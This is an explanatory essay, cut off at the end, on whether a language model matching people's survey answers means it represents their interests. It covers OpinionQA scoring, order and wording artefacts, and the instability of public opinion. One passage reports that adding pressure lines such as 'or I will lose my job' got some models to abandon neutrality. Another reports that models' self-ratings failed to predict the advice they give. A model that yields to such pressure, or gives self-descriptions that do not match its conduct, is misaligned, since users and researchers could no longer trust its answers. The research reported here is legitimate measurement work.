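# Does matching someone's survey answers mean a model represents their interests?

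## What does it mean for a model to match someone's survey answers?

Language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To judge whether a model reflects the views of a person or group, researchers often ask it survey questions and compare its answers with theirs. The degree of agreement is the survey match. Some researchers treat a high match as a sign that the model is aligned with the group, or even represents it. How good a sign this is depends on what a survey answer reveals about the person who gave it.

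Suppose a pollster asks a woman on a low income whether she supports or opposes a carbon tax, which is a charge on fuels in proportion to the carbon dioxide they emit. She opposes it. The tax would add about $400 a year to her petrol and heating bills, but under the same law she would get a yearly refund of $600, which she has never heard of. A language model given a short description of her predicts "oppose", which matches her answer exactly.

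The model has matched her stated opinion, the answer she gives when asked. Nobody has observed her considered judgment, which is the opinion she would hold after getting the relevant information and hearing opposing arguments. If she objected only to the cost, learning about the refund would probably change her mind. Her interest is what is good for her or serves her aims. Theories differ on what determines this, and a later section covers them. An extra $200 a year surely counts toward her interest, though other things may count too.

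Her answer may not be a mistake, though. She may think that a government shouldn't use prices to steer people's habits. The refund doesn't address that objection, so she could read the whole law, hear both sides and still answer "oppose". The pollster records the same answer whether she holds this principle or just missed the news about the refund, and a model that predicts "oppose" is scored as correct in both cases. A model that answered "support" because of the refund would be scored as wrong, even if she would support the law after an hour with the facts.

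### How OpinionQA measures a match

The standard method comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a dataset called OpinionQA. The dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, privacy and personal relationships, taken from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's regularly surveyed panel of US adults. Pew also publishes demographic details about its respondents, so the team could work out how the US public answered each question and how each of 60 groups within it did, such as Democrats, people over 65 and Mormons. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

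A person picks one answer. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, and Santurkar and colleagues made use of this. They showed the model a question with lettered options, read off the probability it assigned to each letter, ignored every other continuation, and rescaled the letters' probabilities so that they added up to one. What comes out has the form of a poll result, with so many per cent on A and so many on B. (They left the "refused" option out of this and compared refusals separately.)

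A researcher can give a model a persona, which is a description of a person, so that it answers as that person would. If the prompt contains only the question, the result shows the model's default stance, the position it takes without a persona.

The comparison between the model's shares and the public's uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats the answer options as evenly spaced points in a row. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps it moves. Steps matter because survey options usually have an order. If everyone in a poll answered "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is closer than one that puts it all on "not at all". A measure that ignored order would rate the two models the same.

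With N options, the furthest that anything can travel is N − 1 steps. So the alignment score for one question is

score = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

where WD is the Wasserstein distance, and the overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 means identical shares.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people choose the first of four ordered options, 30 per cent the second, 20 per cent the third and 10 per cent the fourth, while the model puts everything on the second. To turn the people's answers into the model's, the 40 per cent move one step (0.4), the 30 per cent stay put, the 20 per cent move one step (0.2) and the 10 per cent move two (0.2). The distance is 0.8. Dividing by 3 gives 0.27, and the score is 0.73. Had the model put everything on the fourth option instead, the distance would be 2.0 and the score 0.33. For the woman in the carbon-tax case the sum is simpler, since there are two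 options and all her weight sits on "oppose": a model that puts 90 per cent there scores 0.9. (A score of 0.73 does not mean that the model agrees with 73 per cent of people; the faults of such scores are a subject for the next section.)

### What the first tests found

The nine models Santurkar and colleagues studied are now old, so the findings about them are best read as history. Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the US public as a whole than any of the models did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differed on climate change.

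More surprising was the effect of training on human feedback. A base model has only learned to continue text, mostly from the internet. Developers then adapt it with people's demonstrations and ratings of good answers, partly in order to bring it closer to what people want. OpenAI's adapted models turned out to be further from the public than its base models were, and they had moved towards different people. Respondents earning under $30,000 a year had a score of 0.80 with the base model davinci and 0.69 with text-davinci-003, the most recent of the adapted ones. For respondents earning over $100,000 the figures were 0.78 and 0.71. So the base model was somewhat closer to the poorer group and the adapted one to the richer. (The adapted model from AI21 Labs behaved much like a base model, so this was no law of nature.)

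Part of the explanation is that text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option for most questions. For example, it put over 99 per cent on approval of Joe Biden, whereas even a group of people sympathetic to him would show some disagreement.

Giving models a persona only modestly improved how well they matched a group's answers. The team tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, describing each group in three ways and keeping whichever worked best for each question. Most models moved closer to the group they were given, but by a similar amount for nearly every group, so a model that had matched liberals better than conservatives still did.

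Esin Durmus, one of the team, also led a global version of the study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers assembled GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and put them to a model from their own company, Anthropic. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two sets of answer shares lie from their common average and does not account for the order of the options. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

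Asking the model how someone from a given country would answer shifted the scores towards that country, but some individual answers look like caricature. About 31 per cent of Russians in the survey called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42 per cent called it acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model put 74 per cent on "unacceptable" and 0.5 per cent on "acceptable".

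### How recent models do

Newer models are much better at estimating how a population would answer a survey, but not obviously better at answering as its members would. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compare these two tasks in *Emulate or Estimate?* In emulation, the model answers many times as a member of the population, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of the population would choose each option. On 59 Pew questions about economics, base models were better at emulation and adapted models were mostly better at estimation. With the largest open model they tested, a researcher would have to move 43 per cent of the adapted version's emulated answers to another option to match the human result, compared with 27 per cent for the base version. In estimation, the adapted version missed by 19 per cent and the base version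 by 22. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on estimation, missed by 14 per cent. The 2023 finding about human feedback therefore seems to still hold for emulation, at least in models small enough for their developers to release both versions.

The best current figures on how well models estimate survey answers come from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026). In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, they asked sixteen models to estimate the share of people who gave each answer, then converted each model's accuracy into a number of respondents. A model is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 20 people. On 961 questions from older surveys, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked highest, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. On 250 questions that pollsters asked in October and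 early November 2026, after every model had finished training, the range was 7 to 49.

A sample of 23 people typically misses a 60/40 split by about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 49 by about 7. Assuming that every option is equally popular is as accurate as surveying 4 people. The models' predictions therefore contain real information about public opinion, but their accuracy is uneven. Half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. For surveys of African and Latin American publics, and for GlobalOpinionQA, even the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 people.

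Scaling up models should help with some of this. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* that models match World Values Survey answers steadily better as developers use more computing power for training, though the improvement is slower for populations that write little of the English-language web.

Emulation looks worse in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-6-sol choose between two positions on each of eight Korean policy questions, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Without a persona, the share of its answers favouring a position differed from the Korean public's by an average of 41 percentage points. Giving it a persona with a sex, age, education and region cut the gap to 30 points, and when a life story was added the gap was 31. On one question about balancing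 work and family, every persona took the side that 61 per cent of Koreans take. The personas also didn't reproduce the differences between groups of Koreans. Where the survey showed one group more favourable than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. With personas, all six models tested, from the much older GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-6-sol, were between 23 and 31 points from the public.

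All these results concern groups. The evidence on predicting one person's answers, such as those of the woman in the carbon-tax case, is thinner and less favourable to the models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four models with a simple lookup that predicts a person's answer from their demographic group. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the lookup was right 59 per cent of the time and no model beat it. On World Values Survey questions, with the model giving a single answer per person, all four scored 14 to 22 points below the lookup. A model can therefore estimate quite well how many low-income women oppose a carbon tax and still predict poorly whether this particular woman does.

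### From probe to training target

Santurkar and colleagues offered their tool as a way for developers to understand a model and for users to flag groups it misrepresents, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They worried that a model that matched some group perfectly would match its racist views too, and that a model that adapted itself to each user's group might deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. They also noted that no model can by default match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. In a policy brief that Stanford University published later that year, they added that they had not explored whether, or when, people want language models to align with human opinions.

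Later papers ranked models by how closely they match a group's answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, took questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, added a set about which books people would like to read, and published a leaderboard. (Hashimoto also helped create OpinionQA.) Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined both datasets with 18 others and gave each model a single score, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally common. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The researchers present the score as something for developers to raise, and compare its role to that of the benchmarks that drove progress in other abilities.

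Developers now also train models directly to match survey answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,362 survey questions with 70,000 sets of answer shares from particular groups. In training, they gave the model a group and a question, compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters with the group's real shares, and adjusted the model to reduce the difference. They kept the OpinionQA questions out of the training data and used them for testing. On those questions, training cut the average Wasserstein distance for one small model, Mistral-7B, from 0.153 with the best prompt to 0.096. That is still larger than the distance of about 0.03 between random samples of the real respondents and the full set.

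Several other groups have done similar work. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a training method that focuses on how groups' answers differ. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a commercial model on more than 12 million published sets of group answers from about 40 European countries. It was made for a company that simulates how people respond to things like a metro closure. On opinion surveys of the kinds it had trained on, the model predicted the direction of group differences about as well as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which are far more general models, but the Claude models were more accurate on new questions.

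Most of this work is respectable forecasting and does not obviously conflict with the 2023 warning. Suh and colleagues want to help survey designers test a questionnaire before paying for interviews, so stated opinion is the right thing to predict. If 58 per cent of respondents will answer "oppose", a designer wants a model that predicts 58 per cent, whatever the respondents know about the refund.

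However, researchers often describe this work as doing more than forecasting answers. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on over 400,000 survey records and 44,000 interview dialogues, and they describe their aim as aligning models with human preferences. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models to reproduce the spread of people's answers on tasks that include opinion surveys. One reason they give is to represent a population by matching its distribution of opinions.

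In a training set of this kind, her "oppose" on the carbon tax becomes part of the correct answer for low-income women, along with the answers of others who had not heard of the refund and those who object on principle. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the group's combined shares. If the pollster had mentioned the $600 refund in the question, some of those women would presumably have answered differently, and the same procedure would have trained the model towards different shares, even though the women and the tax were the same.

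## What do survey-match scores measure?

Telling people about the refund gives them a reason to answer the carbon-tax question differently. A language model's answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the tax, such as which option is labeled A. A survey-match score reflects both these unrelated effects and what the model has learned about people's opinions, and in older models the unrelated effects often influenced the score more.

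### The letter A and the even split

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year to collect facts such as a person's sex, schooling, health insurance and income. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. As in OpinionQA, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter, but they repeated this with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many to test.

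If a model responds only to what the options say, its average probability on the letter A should be 1/k, where k is the number of options, because each option takes a turn behind that letter equally often. The researchers measured the departure from this:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability on the letter A across all the orders. Every model had a substantial A-bias. The smallest ones put nearly all their probability on a single letter, and models adapted with human feedback were about as biased as base models.

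A bias towards option A can change a model's match score even when its answers reflect no view of the question. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group oppose the carbon tax and 30 per cent support it, and that a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on A whatever A stands for. If "support" is listed first, the model appears to favour the tax by 70 to 30, and its OpinionQA score is 0.6. If "oppose" is listed first, its score is a perfect 1.

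Averaging over both orders removes the bias, and survey researchers do something similar with people. In the example the average is an even split, which scores 0.8 with this group. That still looks respectable. (The base model davinci scored 0.80 with low-income Americans.)

The real base models behaved much like this. Once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had averaged over the orders, these models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. They gave a near-even split both on the census question about sex, where Americans do split about evenly, and on the question about having given birth in the past year, where nearly everyone answers "no". The adapted models' answers varied more from question to question, but this didn't reliably bring them closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, gave answers nearer to the census than to an even split on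 only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that always splits its answers evenly, as coin flips would, scores highest with whichever group is most divided. It scores 1 with a group that splits 50/50, 0.8 with one that splits 70/30 and 0.6 with one that splits 90/10. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better a model seemed to represent it.

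The team also found this pattern in the opinion questions in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, so it isn't limited to census questions, where an even split could be a reasonable answer because a model has no sex or income. This suggests another explanation for some findings of the 2023 OpinionQA study. It reported that base models were closest to people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and that models in general reflected the views of widowed people and the over-65s poorly. In those polls, the groups closest to base models have the most even answers among income, political and religious groups, while widowed people and the over-65s have the least even answers of any marital or age group.

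The team suspects that the shift towards richer and more educated people after training on human feedback could also be an artefact. This is harder to settle because text-davinci-003 gives near-certain answers, which are far from an even split.

When researchers ask current models to estimate percentages, the best ones do far better than an even split, so the explanation applies mainly to older models answering by letter. Order effects have shrunk but not gone away. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 set-ups of open models, some as recent as Qwen3.6, on choices between two responses to a situation. In all 18 set-ups with enough usable answers, the order of the options affected the choices. The shift ranged from 11 percentage points away from the first option to 16 points towards it.

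### Scales, forced choices and wording

Differences between human populations are often small, so a lean of a few points can matter. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the two directly in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four-point answer scales. They varied the format in two ways that don't change what a question means. They ran each scale from "very important" to "not at all important" and in reverse, and they asked the models to reply either with a number alone or with the words of the option.

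With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the data was 0.114, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the average. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher who flipped the scale halfway through a study could mistake the effect for a cultural shift.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from each country would. Even when software had tuned the prompts for this task, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Part of this gap probably arises because the human figures summarise many people, while the model picks one point on the scale. A single real respondent would usually be some way from the national averages too.

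Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Earlier researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint and also got a ranking. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. The forced answers are therefore a poor guide to how the model answers when it can stay neutral. The lean could still be real, because some real decisions have no midpoint and the model might lean the same way there.

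Researchers often force models to choose an answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire that uses 62 propositions, with no neutral answer, to place people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. Of 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without such prompts, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked one, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. Most of these replies included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions, often followed by arguments for both sides. Adding a line such as "or I will lose my job" got some of the models to choose.

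Small changes of wording mattered as well. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" the propositions, moved it further across the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The team then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write about each proposition, for instance in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions when it chose from options and mostly disagreed with the same 19 when it wrote freely. For Mistral the number was 23. No proposition went the other way. Since every reversal ran from agreeing to disagreeing, the cause may be a general lean towards "agree" in one format, or towards argument in the other, rather than a different political view on 19 separate issues. (These are early-2024 models, and the team expected later ones to be steadier.)

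The score also depends on how the researcher gets answers from the model, even when the questions stay the same. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and varied two settings. The model either answered at once or reasoned in writing first, and the researcher either took the most probable text at each step (greedy decoding) or drew answers at random according to the model's probabilities (sampling). Libovický measured the match as the mean squared difference between the model's average answers and a country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is closer.

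| Comparison | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|
| US and UK respondents | 0.009 |
| Mistral and US respondents (reasoning first, sampling) | 0.022 |
| German and Iranian respondents | 0.069 |
| Mistral and US respondents (reasoning first, greedy) | 0.188 |

In its survey answers, one Mistral model is about as close to Americans as Western countries are to each other when it uses sampling, but nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians when it uses greedy decoding. Libovický found that the average takes about 100 samples to stabilize, and most earlier studies had used between 1 and 10.

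### Right totals, wrong people

The match score depends only on totals, so even after a researcher deals with all of these problems, a model with a perfect score can still be wrong about every person.

Suppose 50 of 100 people answer "yes" to a question and 50 answer "no". The model gets a description of each person and predicts their answer. It predicts "no" for every person who said yes and "yes" for every person who said no. Its predictions still total 50 "yes" and 50 "no", so the distance between the predicted and actual shares is zero and the group score is 1, even though its accuracy on individuals is 0.

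Things can only go this badly with an even split. If a share p of people say yes, and the model's total is also p, then the largest possible share of wrong predictions is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. The lowest possible accuracy is therefore

minimum accuracy = |2p − 1|

If 90 out of 100 people say yes, a model that gets the total right must be right about at least 80 of them, however it assigns the answers. If it assigns them at random in the right proportions, it will be right p² + (1 − p)² of the time on average, where p is the share who say yes. That is 82 per cent here and 50 per cent with an even split. A perfect group score is therefore weakest as evidence about individuals on the questions that divide people most, including many political ones.

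Only the totals decide a single yes-or-no vote, so one might not care who gave which answer. But people's answers to different questions are correlated, and the pattern of correlations contains information about their reasons.

Suppose 50 of the 100 people oppose the carbon tax and 50 oppose a tax on sugary drinks. If the same 50 oppose both, many of them may dislike the government using prices to change people's habits. If the two groups barely overlap, their reasons are probably more specific to each tax. A model could match both totals in either case, so a score that takes one question at a time can't tell the two cases apart. Such a score also leaves out how the woman in the carbon-tax case answered other questions, which may be the best evidence in the survey of whether she objects on principle or just hasn't heard of the refund.

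Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce these links. To make a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, they either put a persona in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that other researchers had trained on posts from Reddit communities where people of a given group answer questions. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

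OpinionGPT came closer than the personas to the human answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups, but it did slightly worse at reproducing the links between questions. To measure those links, the team calculated how strongly groups' average answers to each pair of questions were correlated, for the humans and for the models. They then scored how well the models' pattern of correlations matched the human one, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the personas 0.158. Two random halves of the human sample agreed at 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain the models' low scores.

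This test used group averages, so it can't show whether a simulated person holds a realistic set of opinions. Libovický came closer to testing this by treating each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent. Mistral with reasoning and sampling, the set-up with the best match in the table above, had one of the less human patterns of correlations. On Libovický's measure, its pattern was 1.62 away from that of Americans, while any two of the countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart.

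The simulated respondents were also too consistent. Their answers were more strongly correlated with each other than real people's are, because people hold many opinions that don't fit together neatly. Both studies used small models, so we can't infer much about the largest models from the exact numbers.

### Do the answers predict what a model does?

People mostly ask language models for advice, explanations and drafts, and rarely ask them survey questions. A match would matter more if a model's survey answers predicted its behavior in these other tasks. The evidence that they do is fairly good for simple choices and poor for advice and free text.

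*STONIC* has the most favourable result. Chetvergov and colleagues used 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over the use of AI. For each situation, the model rated several possible responses one at a time, then chose between pairs of them in both orders, and also wrote its own. Of the 35 set-ups, 17 produced enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the typical one, the response with the higher rating won about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Ten set-ups also passed all the team's checks for a reliable effect. A model's ratings therefore give some indication of which option it will pick.

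The link to free text was weaker. The team used software to judge which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power, each output expressed. A model's ranking of the values in its ratings had a typical correlation of 0.73 with the ranking in its choices, but 0.43 with the ranking in its free text. Its answers to a standard 40-item questionnaire about values had a correlation of 0.04 with its free text.

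These figures are rough because the main scoring tool detected no values in almost half of the written answers, and other tools often gave different results. No set-up met the team's own standard for concluding that the ratings and the writing express the same values.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of scoring free text by using a dataset of 104 real queries with five ready-made replies each. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. Together, the ratings and questionnaires show which replies appeal to, say, people who care a lot about security. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, and compared the values and traits in the likelier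 replies with the models' own questionnaire answers.

Two questionnaires about values ranked a given model's values in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74, and the average for two personality questionnaires was 0.77. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores do predict which of these replies they identify with, so the two methods measure related things, but the link is much weaker in these models.

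Part of the reason seems to be that questionnaire items make it obvious what they are about. An item about having "a forgiving nature" plainly concerns agreeableness, and most models were good at naming the trait or value behind an item. They were very poor at naming the trait or value behind a reply. When the team rewrote the items to describe behaviour without the telltale words, the trait behind a personality item explained 24 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, down from 49. For the values questionnaire, the drop was smaller, from 53 per cent to 43, and less certain.

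Their persona test bears most directly on survey match. They told seven of the models to answer as a man or a woman, a younger or an older person, someone on the left or the right, and someone with or without a university education. They then compared the resulting changes with real differences between these groups in the European Social Survey. A score of 1 means the changes run in the same direction as the human differences, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scores averaged 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies.

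A persona can therefore make a model's questionnaire answers more like a group's without making its likely replies more like those the group would favour. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would have missed this difference. However, the test used fixed replies to a limited set of queries, and the models might behave differently in an open conversation.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, studied the advice models give. They turned statements from personality questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and asked ten people about each dilemma. They had 25 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, advise a user on every dilemma 20 times, instructing them to recommend one course.

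All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness, but most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on dilemmas that divided the human annotators. This contrast isn't decisive on its own, because a scale rating and a percentage of recommendations aren't directly comparable. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

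The advice was also far more uniform than people's opinions. Where the annotators split evenly, a model gave the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Switching to another model would add little variety, because among ten models from different families, at least 83 per cent typically agreed.

A model could correctly estimate that half of the public would confront a colleague who spreads lies about them, and still advise almost every user to let it go. The two are consistent, and the advice might even be good. But the estimate would get a perfect score against the public's answers, and that score would not reflect what the model advises people to do.

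In other cases the models went against a clear majority. One user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten annotators would have waited, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. Where eight of the ten annotators agreed, even the strongest models recommended the opposite in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of dilemmas. Ten annotators are not an authority on good advice, but models are likely to depart from common opinion in a fair number of cases.

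### The case for closed questions

Researchers who simulate public opinion still usually use closed questions. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that only 11 of 53 earlier simulation studies included any free text, and only 4 relied mainly on it. They argue that researchers should use more free text, but acknowledge that answers to closed questions are cheap to collect and easy to add up and compare.

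Closed questions also make it easier to compare a model with people, because pollsters have been asking large samples the same ones for decades. Nobody has a matching collection of essays from 60 American demographic groups. Free text also needs interpreting, which software can do very well when the task is simple. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort essays into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and it matched human judges in at least 99 per cent of cases. Identifying which values an answer expresses is much harder, as *STONIC* found.

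Many of the faults can also be fixed. A researcher can shuffle the options, vary the wording, add a neutral answer, let the model reason first and take at least 100 samples. Four options can be ordered 24 ways, so a question with ten wordings has 240 versions, but testing a random sample of them is enough. Even thousands of short answers from a model cost far less than interviews. The researcher can also report how well an even split across the options would have scored, whether the model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's and, where the survey has data on individuals, how many of them the model predicted correctly. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a method before they see the results, so that they can't pick the format that gives the answer they like. They add that their findings don't make survey-based tests of models "fundamentally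 invalid".

But averaging across formats hides what individual users see. If a model supports the carbon tax in half of the formats and opposes it in the other half, its average support is a stable 50 per cent, but each user asks in one particular way and gets one particular answer. This is a good reason to follow Röttger and colleagues in making local claims about how a model answered in a specific setting, instead of global claims about its opinions. A survey can support the claim that a model's answers in these formats were closest to those of low-income Americans, but not the much broader claim that the model represents low-income Americans.

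Better questionnaires won't make a model's answers match its conduct either, so anyone who wants to know what advice it gives has to look at that advice.

### If the match were perfect

These are all faults of measurement, and we can imagine a model and a test without them. Suppose the model answers every question exactly as each person would, in any order and any wording, so that its totals, its individual predictions and the links between its answers are all right. Suppose it also acts on those answers when it gives advice or makes decisions.

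For the woman in the carbon-tax case, this model answers "oppose". If she asks it to fill in a consultation form on her behalf, it opposes the tax there too, so even a better test would show no mismatch. But if cost was her only objection, the model has helped her argue against a law that would leave her with more money.

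## How much do survey answers tell us about what a person wants?

We can learn no more about the woman from a model that copies her "oppose" than from the answer itself. Suppose the pollster calls back in six months and she now supports the carbon tax, though nothing about it has changed. It would be unclear which answer the model should have matched. Such reversals are common, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what they mean.

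### People who change sides

The classic evidence is Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which compared the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to questions on policies such as school desegregation and foreign aid. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side both times.

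People's 1956 and 1958 answers predicted their 1960 answers equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been better predictors.

Converse concluded that on any given issue the public contains a hard core of people whose opinion never moves, and that nearly everyone else answers at random. If the hard core is a share s of the public, the share of people who take the same side twice is

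s + (1 − s) / 2

because half of those who answer at random repeat themselves by luck. For this to equal 13 in 20, s has to be 0.3, so on a typical question 30 per cent of people would have an opinion and 70 per cent would not. The theory fitted best on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. There, Converse put the hard core at under 20 per cent of the electorate.

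Answers with no opinion behind them became known as nonattitudes. Converse thought that the people who gave them still cared about some issues. One man might follow race policy closely and ignore foreign aid, while his neighbour did the opposite. So the woman's "oppose" could reflect a real opinion or none, depending on whether she follows energy taxes.

Some people will even give opinions on laws that don't exist. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up, should be repealed. A third gave a definite opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a news item from his old university, the University of Cincinnati. Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that a significant minority of the British public will do the same.

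People give opinions on invented issues partly because of how they are questioned. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, varied how interviewers asked about such issues and handled "don't know", and concluded that people answer in large part because they feel pressed to. When interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" as a choice, only about one person in ten still took a side. Some of those who did may have been expressing a real attitude, such as a general distrust of acts of Congress, even though they had no opinion of the invented act.

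### Answers made on the spot

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, agree that answers are unstable but think that most people who change sides have many thoughts about the issue. Among Americans interviewed in both January and June 1980, only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times to questions such as whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. About 30 per cent would have done so by chance.

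Zaller and Feldman's explanation is that most people are ambivalent. They hold a mix of considerations, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. When asked a question, they recall a few of these, especially any that the news or an earlier question has brought to mind, and average them into an answer. Zaller and Feldman cite an interview in which the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild asked a man whether the government should guarantee people an income. He thought that most of the rich didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work, and his answer depended on which of these he was thinking about.

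Suppose the woman in the carbon-tax case has ten considerations about the tax, six against it and four in favour. Each time someone asks, she recalls three at random and goes with the majority. There are 120 possible sets of three, and 80 of them include at least two against the tax, so she will say "oppose" two-thirds of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer in two interviews is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56 per cent.

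If an earlier question about floods always brings one of her favourable considerations to mind, she will oppose the tax only when the other two she thinks of are both against it, which happens in 15 of 36 cases. She now answers "support" 58 per cent of the time, although she still has the same ten considerations, most of them against the tax.

Real answers can move further than that. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half of the sample whether Russia should let American reporters in, which most people favoured, and 73 per cent of that half were then willing to admit communist reporters.

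Changing a few words can have a similar effect. In the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey randomly gave people different versions of a question about government spending. Kenneth Rasinski reported in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1989 that between a fifth and a quarter of respondents thought the country was spending too little on "welfare", while just under two-thirds thought it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have held much the same views, so the gap of about 40 points has to come from the wording.

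(Language models also react to wording and order, as the last section described. But a model's lean towards the letter A has nothing to do with the subject, whereas the question about American reporters gave people a reason, namely fairness.)

### Whether there is a preference to represent

Larry Bartels uses results like these in "Democracy with Attitudes" (2003) to question whether citizens' preferences between policies are definite enough for a government to follow, as theories of democracy tend to assume. He accepts that people have attitudes, meaning that they feel favourably or unfavourably towards things. But a person's attitudes towards "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" can conflict, and there is often no neutral way to decide which is their real view of the spending. If there isn't, there may be no definite preference to represent.

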